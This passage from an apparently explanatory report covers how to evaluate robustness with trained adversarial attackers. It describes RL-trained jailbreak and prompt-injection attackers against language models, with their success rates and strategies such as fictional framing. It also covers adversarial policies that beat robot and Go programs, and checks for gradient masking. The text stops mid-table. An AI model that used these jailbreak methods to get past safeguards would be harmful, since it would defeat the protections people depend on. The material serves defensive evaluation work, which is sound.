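If all four attempts have the same score, each score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula would then give 0/0, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantages to zero. The attacker therefore learns nothing from such a group, whether the attempts all failed or all succeeded.

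Attempts in a group often get equal scores when the model is robust and the score only records success or failure. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, all 16 attempts in a group will fail about 85% of the time. Tava's experiment used groups of 16 and this kind of score, and 39% of groups had unequal scores at the start of training, compared with 89% at the end.

Graded scores, like those in the example, can let the attacker learn before its first success. *Learning to Inject* (2026) also bases the attacker's reward on how each attempt compares with the best so far. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) instead shows the attacker its best previous attempt and encourages it to do better.

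### Choosing where the attacker starts

For a small game-playing network, training from scratch means starting with random weights. A language model with random weights could not write a sentence, so a language-model attacker starts from an ordinary language model that has not been trained to attack. The table compares this starting point with three others.

| Starting point | What it can find | What it may miss |
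|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | Strategies that the training-time attacker dropped or never tried | Difficult attacks, if it has no early successes to learn from |
| Early checkpoint of the training-time attacker | Attacks from a wider range than the final version uses | Strategies that were already rare at that stage |
| Finished training-time attacker | Stronger versions of known attacks | Strategies that it has almost stopped using |
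| Attacker trained on other models | Weaknesses that the models share | Weaknesses specific to this model, unless further training finds them |

An attacker model can improve quickly with training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested attackers against GPT-4.1 on held-out requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Before training, the reasoning model Qwen3.5 9B never succeeded, usually because it refused to write attacks. After 200 training steps against the frozen GPT-4.1, it succeeded on 79.1% of the requests with a single message.

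A model needs practice at exploiting the target's weaknesses to become a good attacker. Removing its safety training so that it will write attacks is not enough. An uncensored version of Qwen2.5 14B, allowed several messages per attack, succeeded on 52.5% of the AdvBench requests. The ordinary version succeeded on 59.1% before it was trained as an attacker and 90.0% afterward.

Early checkpoints of the attacker can have some skill and still produce a wide range of attacks. After eight updates in one of Tava's runs, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 42% of test requests, up from 4%, and its attacks were slightly more varied than at the start. The other two runs had already lost some variety by then, so the best checkpoint may differ between runs. Tava did not restart training from these checkpoints.

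An attacker trained on other models has the advantage of starting with some successes. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their best attacker only against GPT-4.1, but it succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three smaller models. Attacks can transfer much less well to stronger models. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker only against Llama 3.1 8B. With ten attempts per AdvBench request, its attacks succeeded on 98.8% of requests against that model, 71.0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.0% against GPT-5 mini. They replayed the attacks unchanged against the two stronger models, so these figures do not show how much the attacker could have improved by training against them.

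Continuing the training-time attacker can save training because it is already skilled against a similar model, but it may miss blind spots that a new attacker would find. Reinforcement learning can only reward strategies that the attacker tries. Suppose a blind spot needs a strategy that an untrained attacker uses once in 100 attempts. At that rate, the strategy would appear about 369 times in a run the size of Tava's. If the training-time attacker now uses it only once in 100,000 attempts, there is about a 31% chance that it would appear even once in the same run.

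A single success could revive the strategy. In a group of 16 with one success, the successful attempt has an advantage of 3.87, while each failure has an advantage of −0.26. But the attacker may never make that attempt. If its old strategies still work occasionally, training will keep rewarding them instead. If they all fail, every group has equal scores, so the attacker learns nothing.

Gleave and colleagues describe a similar problem in games. Two players that train together can reach a local equilibrium, where no small change in strategy helps either of them, although a very different strategy might win easily. An attacker that continues training from the old opponent starts inside that equilibrium and makes small changes, while one that starts from random weights is probably outside it.

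The training-time attacker may find attacks that an untrained one would miss, especially complex ones. An evaluator with the resources for both should run them separately and count a case as broken if either succeeds. If the evaluator continues training the old attacker, it may help to measure the KL penalty from the original language model, as Bullwinkel and colleagues and Tava do. A penalty measured from the old attacker would pull the new one back towards how the old one behaved.

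### How attackers lose variety

AdvGRPO, a method from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, first trains an attacker against a frozen model. It can then alternate between training the attacker and a defender, updating one for ten steps while the other stays fixed. The attackers became effective, but most of their attacks ended up presenting the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

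The researchers observed this narrowing in attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, so freezing the target does not prevent it. They attribute the narrowing to the reward, which reinforces whichever framing works reliably and gives the attacker no incentive to find another.

Tava, also at Microsoft, reproduced the loss of variety in November 2026 with different models and training rules. Tava trained a Qwen2.5 14B attacker and a Phi-4-mini defender together for 12 rounds, updating the attacker twice and the defender once in each round. Tava measured variety with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. The measure was the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, divided by the untrained attacker's average.

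The table shows the results at the end of training. Success is the share of 26 test requests for which the attacker's first attempt worked against the original, untrained defender.

| Run | Variety remaining | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

The attackers lost 37% to 39% of their initial variety while becoming much more successful. Part of the measured loss may be due to length, because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the remaining variety was 0.68 to 0.72. Tava also used interim results to decide when to stop, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

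The mix of strategies changed as well. Fictional and hypothetical framing rose from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% late in training. It ended at 79% in the first run but only 32% in the third, where contextual manipulation made up another 30%. These two runs had almost the same embedding score, so the score alone did not show how many strategies the attacker was using.

Tava did not include a frozen defender for comparison, so the experiment does not show whether training the two models together contributed to the narrowing. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results against the frozen GPT-4.1 suggest that the narrowing can occur without joint training.

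These findings are a reason to use a new attacker rather than the one from training, but AdvGRPO gives a reason for caution. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started co-training with an untrained attacker, the defender dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. In their ablation study, skipping the attacker's initial training made the finished defenders less robust on average. The success rate of one set of stored jailbreaks rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, though results varied widely between seeds.

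When the defender is also learning, it can pull too far ahead of the attacker. A frozen model cannot improve, so an untrained attacker has time to catch up. Training may still fail if the model is so robust that the attacker never succeeds. Even in co-training, the defender does not always dominate. Tava started both models from scratch, and the attacker's success rate rose from about 4% to 40% during training. The defender received only half as many updates as the attacker, which may have helped the attacker keep up.

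Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the AdvGRPO defenders on standard benchmarks. Training against the larger attacker reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 18.8% to 4.7%, but the success rate of a collection of role-play jailbreaks fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the smaller drop. Neither figure measures how well the defender would resist a new attacker trained to beat it.

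### Keeping the attacks varied

The simplest remedy is to train several attackers with different random seeds. Gleave and colleagues trained five against each victim and kept the best. If each run had an independent 30% chance of finding a given blind spot, five runs would have an 83% chance of finding it. Runs that start from the same language model share some of its tendencies, so different starting models should help more than different seeds alone. The evaluator should also keep the successful attacks from every run, since the attacker with the highest success rate may have missed an unusual weakness that another found.

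GPT-Red's developers trained it against many defenders for a similar reason. An evaluator interested in only one model can still use others to give the attacker early successes. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that earlier work on prompt injection combined scores from several target models when successes were rare.

Another approach makes the attacker's wording less predictable. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared ordinary training with two such methods. One added a reward for unpredictable wording, and the other, OPEFO, adjusted the updates to keep predictability steady. The variety score is again based on distances between embeddings.

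| Method | Attack success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.9% | 0.30 |
| Reward for unpredictable wording | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.30 |

The first method slightly increased variety but lowered the success rate by about ten points. The attacker moved from novels to documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but still put the request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional setting. OPEFO made almost no difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward needs to depend on strategy, because different wordings can express the same idea.

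Researchers have long wanted attackers that are both varied and effective, a goal stated in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). Song and colleagues reward variety at two levels. At the first, a judge labels the strategies in each attack in a group, and the attacker earns more for strategies that are rare in that group. The main part of this reward is −log q, where q is the strategy's share of the group's attacks, so a strategy with an 80% share earns 0.22 and one with a 5% share earns 3.00.

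At the second level, the attacker earns a reward for attacks whose embeddings differ from those of other attacks. Embeddings mostly reflect the subject of the request. In one test, pairs of attacks that used different strategies on the same request had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.35 for pairs that used the same strategy on different requests. Song and colleagues therefore remove the part of the embedding that identifies the request before measuring the distance.

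Both rewards apply only to attacks that work reasonably well. Without this condition, the attacker could earn reward for new attacks that fail. In a test on 30 requests, removing the condition raised the variety score from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut first-attempt success from 66.7% to 41.3%.

With both rewards, the attacker had about twice the variety score of SEMA, a similar attacker without them, and a slightly higher success rate against the model it trained on. But when Song and colleagues roughly doubled the weight on variety, success within five attempts fell from 93.3% to 73.3%. The list of strategies is fixed, so the first reward cannot detect a strategy that nobody has named, though the second might still reward it for looking different.

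Padmakumar and colleagues had less consistent results when they rewarded attackers for variety. Some attackers became more varied and more successful on new goals, but training was less stable and some runs produced very poor attackers.

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) train an attacker in rounds. After each round, they teach the target to refuse the attacks found and reset the attacker to its original weights. The old attacks then earn little reward, so the attacker has to look for different ones. The researchers compared this with the same training method without rounds. Attacks from the method with rounds succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained to refuse attacks from the method without them. In the reverse test, the success rate was 0.07%. The rounds added about 6% to the training time.

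The comparison changed the target and reset the attacker at the same time, so it does not show how much the reset contributed. An evaluator using this method also has to keep the finished model frozen. They could retrain a copy between rounds, then run every attack on the original model and count only those that work.

Yun and colleagues found that embedding distance could be high even when most attacks fell into a few categories, so they also compared the categories. Their categories were types of harm, such as privacy violations and hate speech. An attacker could cover all these types of harm with a single strategy, so an evaluator looking for blind spots also needs to classify attacks by how they work.

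### Testing the attacker and sorting its successes

Testing on new goals shows whether the attacker has learned a general weakness or only memorised attacks for its training cases. Padmakumar and colleagues' best attacker, as judged on validation goals, had an average success rate of 85% on the kinds of goal it trained on and 29.35% on new kinds. The untrained model's rates were 33.89% and 20.87%. A language model scored attacks on the familiar goals and automatic detectors scored those on the new ones, so the change in goals may not explain the whole drop. Success on some of the new goals peaked after the first pass through the training data, which suggests that further training made the attacker too specialised.

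A real attacker may also practise on the exact task they plan to attack. *Learning to Inject* trains on each combination of goal and task until the attack fully succeeds or the query budget runs out. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* treats testing on the attacker's own training examples as the stronger threat model. Results on those examples help show whether particular cases can be broken, while results on new examples show how widely the weakness applies, so an evaluator should report the two separately.

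Peng and colleagues trained a separate PISmith attacker against each defence. They started each one from the same small Qwen model, trained it on 100 question-answering examples, and then tested it on a different benchmark. Using one attacker for all the defences would have favoured those it had not been trained against.

Checking by hand matters because both judges and detectors make mistakes. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that their detectors can miss a harmful response in an unexpected form or mistake an unfamiliar refusal for a success. They also found goals with a success rate of zero because the software that wrote the attacker's instructions had changed the goal, so the attacker was not pursuing the goal that the detector checked for. Some failed attempts are therefore worth reading as well, especially if every attempt at a goal failed.

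The last step is to sort the verified successes by strategy. Song and colleagues used a list of 397 detailed strategies, separate from the list used in their reward, and labelled every message in a conversation because one attack can combine several strategies. An attacker with more successes will usually have used more strategies, so Song and colleagues compared attackers at equal numbers of successes. Their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA against three commercial models.

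The models also had different weaknesses. Fictional framing was the most common successful strategy against GPT-5 mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions were the most common against Claude Opus 4.6. The ten most common strategies made up only about half of the total for each model. An attacker that relied on one or two strategies could therefore make a model look robust when it was robust only to those strategies.

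The evaluator can look for blind spots by comparing the successful strategies with those in the model's training attacks. One success with a strategy absent from training may reveal more than many with familiar strategies. If the developer does not release the training attacks, an outside evaluator can still report the successful strategies but cannot tell which were new to the model.

### Using the new attacks for training

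Developers will usually want to train the model on the attacks that broke it. The attacker that produced them is then part of training, so testing the retrained model requires a new attacker. Gleave and colleagues found that retraining a victim stopped one attacker, but repeating their method produced another that won in a different way.

Running the old attacker again is a useful check that the repair worked, but a new claim of robustness needs a fresh attacker that starts without the previous one's weights or examples. The evaluator should also keep some goals and tasks out of the repair, or the developer may fix only the cases in the test.

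Yun and colleagues' results show how easily a developer can skip this step. Models trained on the attacks from all their rounds resisted 99.71% of attacks on average, including attacks from several other methods. But none of these attacks came from a fresh attacker, because all the attackers were trained before the final models existed.

A developer may need to repeat the cycle several times. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors to train each of its main models since GPT-5.2. Each round can make the model more robust, but the robustness figure for the released version has to come from an attacker trained after the last change. If the developer then repairs serious weaknesses found by that attacker, the figure applies only to the version before the repair.

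## Two worked cases: simulated robots and Go programs

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers at Berkeley, the research institute FAR.AI and elsewhere repaired game-playing programs several times to resist known attackers. Each repair largely stopped the attacker that had prompted it, but the repaired program then lost to a new attacker. Games suit these experiments because the rules determine which moves are allowed and who has won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded.

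### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play, practising against copies or earlier versions of the players in the same game. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won about 48% of games. The attacker took the blocker's place, started from random weights and trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. It won 87% of games while lying on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

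The runner failed because of what it observed about the blocker's position. When the researchers replaced this information with a fixed, typical value, the runner won 99% of games against the attacker. The same change made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, which then won 78% of games. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

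The researchers then tried to repair the runner by training it further, in two versions. One trained only against the attacker, and the other faced either the attacker or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each game. Both repairs cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. However, the first version could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker, and the second lost to it 57% of the time, about nine points worse than before the repair.

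Both repairs worked against the old attacker. But when the researchers used the same method to train a new attacker against each repaired runner, the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had. They won by lying flat on the ground so that the runner tripped over them. Gleave and colleagues see this as some progress, because the repaired runners no longer fell over merely from observing an odd opponent, and the new attackers had to obstruct them physically. The second test took little computation, since training an attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

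### KataGo and the cyclic attack

These robots played worse than people would, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The usual measure of the amount of search is the number of visits per move, and each visit adds roughly one position to the tree of continuations. At 4,096 visits per move, the 2022 version of KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

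The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It played against a frozen copy, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead. The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so it trained first against early, weak versions and then against later ones.

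The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. A game of Go ends when both players pass consecutively. The attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then added a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

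Next, they trained a new attacker from random weights against the repaired program. It won all 1,048 games without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. It also beat the unrepaired version in 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training this attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and about a hundred times as much as training the first attacker.

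In the new strategy, called the cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

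The cyclic weakness existed before the repair, since the same attacker won 97.3% of games against the unrepaired version at 4,096 visits. The first attacker probably missed it because the passing trick was easier to learn and already won almost every game. Once the repair blocked that trick, the next attacker had to find another weakness to win.

### Training on chosen positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the cyclic attacker lost all 50 games against the newest network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, using the equivalent of about 1,155 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU. It then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different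 cyclic attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks and two further defences. The original cyclic attacker won no games against KataGo's adversarially trained networks. Further training, using 8% as much compute as the defence, raised the attacker's win rate to 92%. The paper's figures suggest that the 8% is the attacker's extra training as a share of all KataGo's training after December 2022, most of which was ordinary self-play.

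They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. Go's superko rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. The "gift" attacker sets up positions in which KataGo gives away two stones and needs to recapture one, but the superko rule forbids the recapture. This lets the attacker save a group of stones that should have died. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although that network is superhuman at an estimated 64 visits.

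In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the superko rule applies. His best guess is that the network had overgeneralised from ordinary games, where the choice of rule almost never matters and similar shapes are often harmless.

In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attacker and from a newer cyclic attacker to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. Testing with only these two attackers would have missed how vulnerable KataGo still was. Tseng and colleagues trained an older cyclic attacker against the May network for 293 GPU-days, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 by luring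 KataGo into larger rings. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Since KataGo could learn to resist any particular attacker, Tseng and colleagues asked whether enough repetitions would use up the supply of attacks. Their second defence, iterated adversarial training, started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. Each round had two steps:

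1. Train the program, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
2. Train the attacker against the new version of the program.

In each of nine rounds, the program quickly learned to beat the latest attacker, usually winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept its resistance to earlier attackers, probably because their games stayed in its training data. All the attackers used rings, but they varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who knew how to beat one attacker could almost certainly have beaten them all, but the program had to learn each variation separately.

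The final program beat the first eight attackers. The ninth attacker, which the program had never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers outside the nine rounds, with no access to the intermediate versions of the program. One of them, the "atari" attacker, leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It won 81% of games at 512 visits.

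Training the atari attacker took less than 5% of the compute behind the defended program, but that total includes the years of ordinary training that produced the 2022 version of KataGo. A developer might care more about how the attack compares with the compute used for robustness alone. The nine rounds, including the attackers the program trained against, used about 6,600 GPU-days. Training the atari attacker used 1,401, about 21% as much.

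Finding attacks took most of the compute used for the defence. Training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, and training the program against them took 282, about one-eighteenth as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a faster way of producing varied attacks might make the defence work, because defending against each attack takes little compute once it has been found.

### A different network architecture

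KataGo's developer had suggested that the program's convolutional network might be the cause. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might learn to judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local test that fails on large rings. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore replaced this network with a vision transformer, in which each part of the board can draw directly on information from every other part. They trained it from scratch by self-play, and at 65,536 visits it played at about the level of the best human professionals.

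The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it had trained only against convolutional networks. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The further training took a lot of compute, 409 GPU-days compared with 563 to train the transformer itself. The result shows that convolution is not the sole cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might behave differently. Self-play is a more likely cause, because rings are rare when a program plays against itself.

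KataGo has since adopted transformers for its own networks. In 2026, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reported in *Transformers are here* that the new networks play better and misread complicated fights less often. These gains are in ordinary positions, and the 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect them to extend to cyclic attacks. Finding out would require new attacks on these networks.

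### Where the attackers started

Tseng and colleagues describe their attackers as freshly trained. Each trained against the program under test but started from an existing checkpoint, whereas the robot attackers and the first two KataGo attackers started from random weights. The table shows the attackers' starting points and their results against the first two defences. The compute shares count all the training of each program and each attacker, including the training that produced the attacker's starting checkpoint.

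| Defended program | Attacker | Starting point | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | Early checkpoint | 91% at 512 visits | Falls sharply above 1,024 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Newer cyclic | 2023 cyclic attacker | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | 2023 cyclic attacker | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
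| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | Eighth attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | Early checkpoint | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Stalling | Original cyclic attacker | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 9% |

The early checkpoint comes from the training run that produced the original cyclic attacker. At that stage, the attacker could beat KataGo at one visit but had not yet learned to use rings. The stalling attacker begins the game by passing several times.

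The conclusion that the defended programs were still beatable holds despite these starting points, because a real attacker could also build on earlier work. But the starting points make it harder to interpret how much training the attacks needed. An attacker that began from random weights might have needed far more training to beat a defended program, or might never have started to win.

Most of the new attacks were cyclic, but this finding calls for caution because most of the attackers could already play a cyclic attack at the start. The atari attacker is better evidence that the weakness is easy to find, since it started without a cyclic attack and still ended up forming rings. However, its starting checkpoint came from the same run as the attacker that began the nine rounds, so it was not strictly trained from scratch. Its final strategy also kept some of the checkpoint's patterns of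 play.

Starting late also had advantages. Most of the attackers that continued from a strong cyclic attacker still won many games at high visits, while the win rates of both attackers from the early checkpoint fell. The stalling attacker was an exception, because it started late and its win rate also fell. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends heavily on the path each training run happens to take. For example, the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, which made the program look robust, but the ninth attacker later beat the versions of the program from all three rounds.

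KataGo's developer offers an explanation in his comment on *Beyond the Board*. Fights around a ring can differ in the size of the ring, the safety of the stones inside it and many other ways, so the number of distinct situations is enormous. He expects any one attacker to find one or two flaws somewhat arbitrarily and exploit those without discovering the many others. If he is right, researchers can learn little about how many flaws remain from the particular attack a new attacker finds.

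A search that deliberately keeps many different attacks might reveal more of them. For example, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search, a method that collects good solutions of many kinds, to look for game situations that expose an agent's weaknesses. It needs no gradients and doesn't require training an attacker.

### Evidence of partial progress

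The defences made KataGo harder to beat when it had time to search. At 4,096 visits, the original cyclic attacker won 97% of games against the 2022 version, while the atari and stalling attackers won only 4% and 5% against the version from the nine rounds. The attackers that did best at high visits took at least 9% of the compute used to produce their targets, and none matched the original attacker's 97% win rate.

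The atari attacker won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original attacker had needed to beat the undefended KataGo. Raising the program's search to 1,024 visits then took slightly more than four times the compute, and the attacker made little further progress. The defence had therefore done little to slow down an attack on a program that searches briefly, but it had made an attack on a program that searches longer take much more compute.

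More search only partly protects the defended Go programs. Tseng and colleagues compared how quickly extra search helped each program against its attackers and against a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. Against the strongest attackers, the program needed more extra search to recover than it needed to overcome its copy.

A human expert's attempts to reproduce the attacks give mixed evidence of how much the defences helped. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that Pelrine reproduced the gift attack only at one visit and failed several times at 256 and 512. He needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the newer cyclic attacks against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. But with the larger rings, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The difficulty depended on which variation he tried, so a developer who had seen only his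 first 20 failures would have thought the network more robust than it was.

The nine rounds also made the program slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 version of KataGo beat the final program in 66% of games, though both remained far stronger than any human.

### What carries over to language models

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to achieve robustness. The attacker has a limited set of legal moves, the program on average plays far better than people, and playing well should not conflict with resisting attacks. If adversarial training falls short there, they expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

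The comparison is limited because a Go program has to keep playing, while a language model can refuse a request or ask a person to approve an action. A company that hosts a model can also notice repeated attempts and change its defences before an attacker has finished learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence for Go as well, but an attacker with a private copy of KataGo can practise unobserved for months. The compute shares are specific to Go for similar reasons, so 5% of a language model's training compute may not be enough, or necessary, to break it.

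Language models also need to be tested with a new attacker after each round of retraining, and some encouraging results in language-model research have not yet had this kind of test. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains a language model and an attacker against each other, then measures the attack success rate (ASR) of three general attack methods and of its own trained attacker on a Qwen model.

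| Attack | ASR on the original model | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |
| The attacker from training | 55.6% | 11.3% |

The defence was mainly meant to stop attacks like PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts and revise them in response to the model. GCG, which uses gradients to search for text that need not make sense, kept more of its success. The improvement is large, and three of the four attacks adapt to the finished model. The fourth, the attacker from training, wrote new prompts for the test but did not adapt to the finished model. In Go, the equivalent attackers won few or no games at this stage and recovered only after further training.

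New defences can also become targets. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight generations. In the fifth and sixth generations of the humanoid study, the attackers shifted towards the newly added defence. The study had only one run per robot, so it cannot show how common this is.

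*AutoDojo* (2026) argues that if a developer trained a prompt-injection detector on the attacks found by the paper's own search, the search would run again against the new detector and look for whatever still worked. It found the strongest robustness in CaMeL and a similar defence, ROPE, which restrict where the details of an agent's actions may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. KataGo's hard-coded rule about passing was a repair of this type. It ended the passing trick completely, and the cyclic attacker won no games that way, but the rule could not protect KataGo from a weakness unrelated to passing.

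## Telling a robust model from a weak attacker

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack was too weak to find an adversarial example that exists. PISmith's failures in *RAISED*, for instance, could have either cause.

A failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a vulnerable model, so an evaluator has to test the attack as well as the model. Suppose an evaluator is initially 80% sure that a new defence has a serious weakness. If the attack would find such a weakness 95% of the time, its failure should lower that figure to about 17%. If the attack would find it only 30% of the time, the figure should fall only to 74%.

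### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks, each with a result that a working attack should produce.

| Check | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a similar model without the defence | Success on nearly every input | A mistake in the attack's code or settings |
| Double the number of steps or queries | Little or no further success | The search stopped too early |
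| Allow larger changes to the input | Success never falls and eventually reaches 100% | The attack is not working properly |
| Start again from other random points | Similar success | The result depended on luck |
| Run an attack that does not use gradients | Less success than with gradients | The gradients are misleading |

The undefended model should differ from the defended one as little as possible. Developers sometimes add a component to offset a side effect of their defence, and that component, rather than the defence, may stop the attack. If a model with the component but without the defence still looks robust, the attack is probably too weak. If a defence makes random choices, the evaluator can hold those choices constant and check that the attack then succeeds.

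The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, with the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, Carlini and colleagues say that the success rate of white-box attacks generally levels off within 100 or 1,000 steps. They see little reason to limit a white-box attacker to 100 steps, because almost anyone who can compute 100 can compute 1,000. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, and one white-box attack needed a million steps. Checking that success has levelled off is not enough by itself, because the search may be stuck.

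An evaluator can check an attack by loosening the threat model until the correct result is known. If an attacker may change every pixel by half the brightness range, they can turn any image solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. If accuracy stays above that level, the attack is faulty. Text has no equivalent limit, but an evaluator testing prompt injection could let the attacker write the user's own request, with a harmless goal. The agent should then nearly always comply.

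Carlini and colleagues report that ten random starting points have been enough in earlier work on images. Trained attackers can vary much more. Some rounds of the Go experiment produced weak ones, so a single failed training run is weak evidence of robustness.

Carlini and colleagues advise comparing gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on each input, because the two can have similar average success rates even if only the gradient-free attack succeeds on some inputs. They also suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per input. This random search should succeed less often than a white-box attack. Comparing gradient-based and gradient-free attacks is less useful for models that behave randomly, since randomness can also defeat gradient-free attacks.

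These checks can reveal a bad evaluation, but passing them does not prove that an evaluation is good. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect some useless defences to pass every check, and they note that Mądry and colleagues' defence, one of the strongest then known, does not meet every item.

### Gradient masking

A common reason for an attack to fail these checks is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples still exist. For example, a developer could multiply all of a classifier's scores by 1,000. The order of the scores does not change, so the classifier gives the same answers and is exactly as vulnerable. But if the correct label led by one point before, it now leads by 1,000, and the probabilities of the wrong labels are so small that a computer rounds them to zero. The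 cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then also zero, so a simple gradient attack has no direction to follow.

The obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found are one form of gradient masking. Developers can also cause masking by accident, for example through numerical errors, according to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021).

Masking can also mislead measures that do not run an attack. CLEVER is meant to estimate how much an attacker must change an image to fool a network. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that CLEVER can overestimate this amount when gradients are uninformative, so its score is not a guaranteed minimum. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it without designing an attack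 for each network.

The main symptoms of a weak attack are unexpected rankings, in which one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, gradient-free attacks beat gradient attacks, or adversarial images computed on another network fool the model more often than those computed on the model itself. The ImageNet classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested had the last of these symptoms.

The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence showed several signs of masking. It gives a classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, makes a prediction from several of the network's layers and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. Its developers tested it with AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss around an image and found a spiky surface, which became much smoother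 when they fixed the random choices. They then improved a standard gradient attack in stages, testing each version on 100 CIFAR10 images.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
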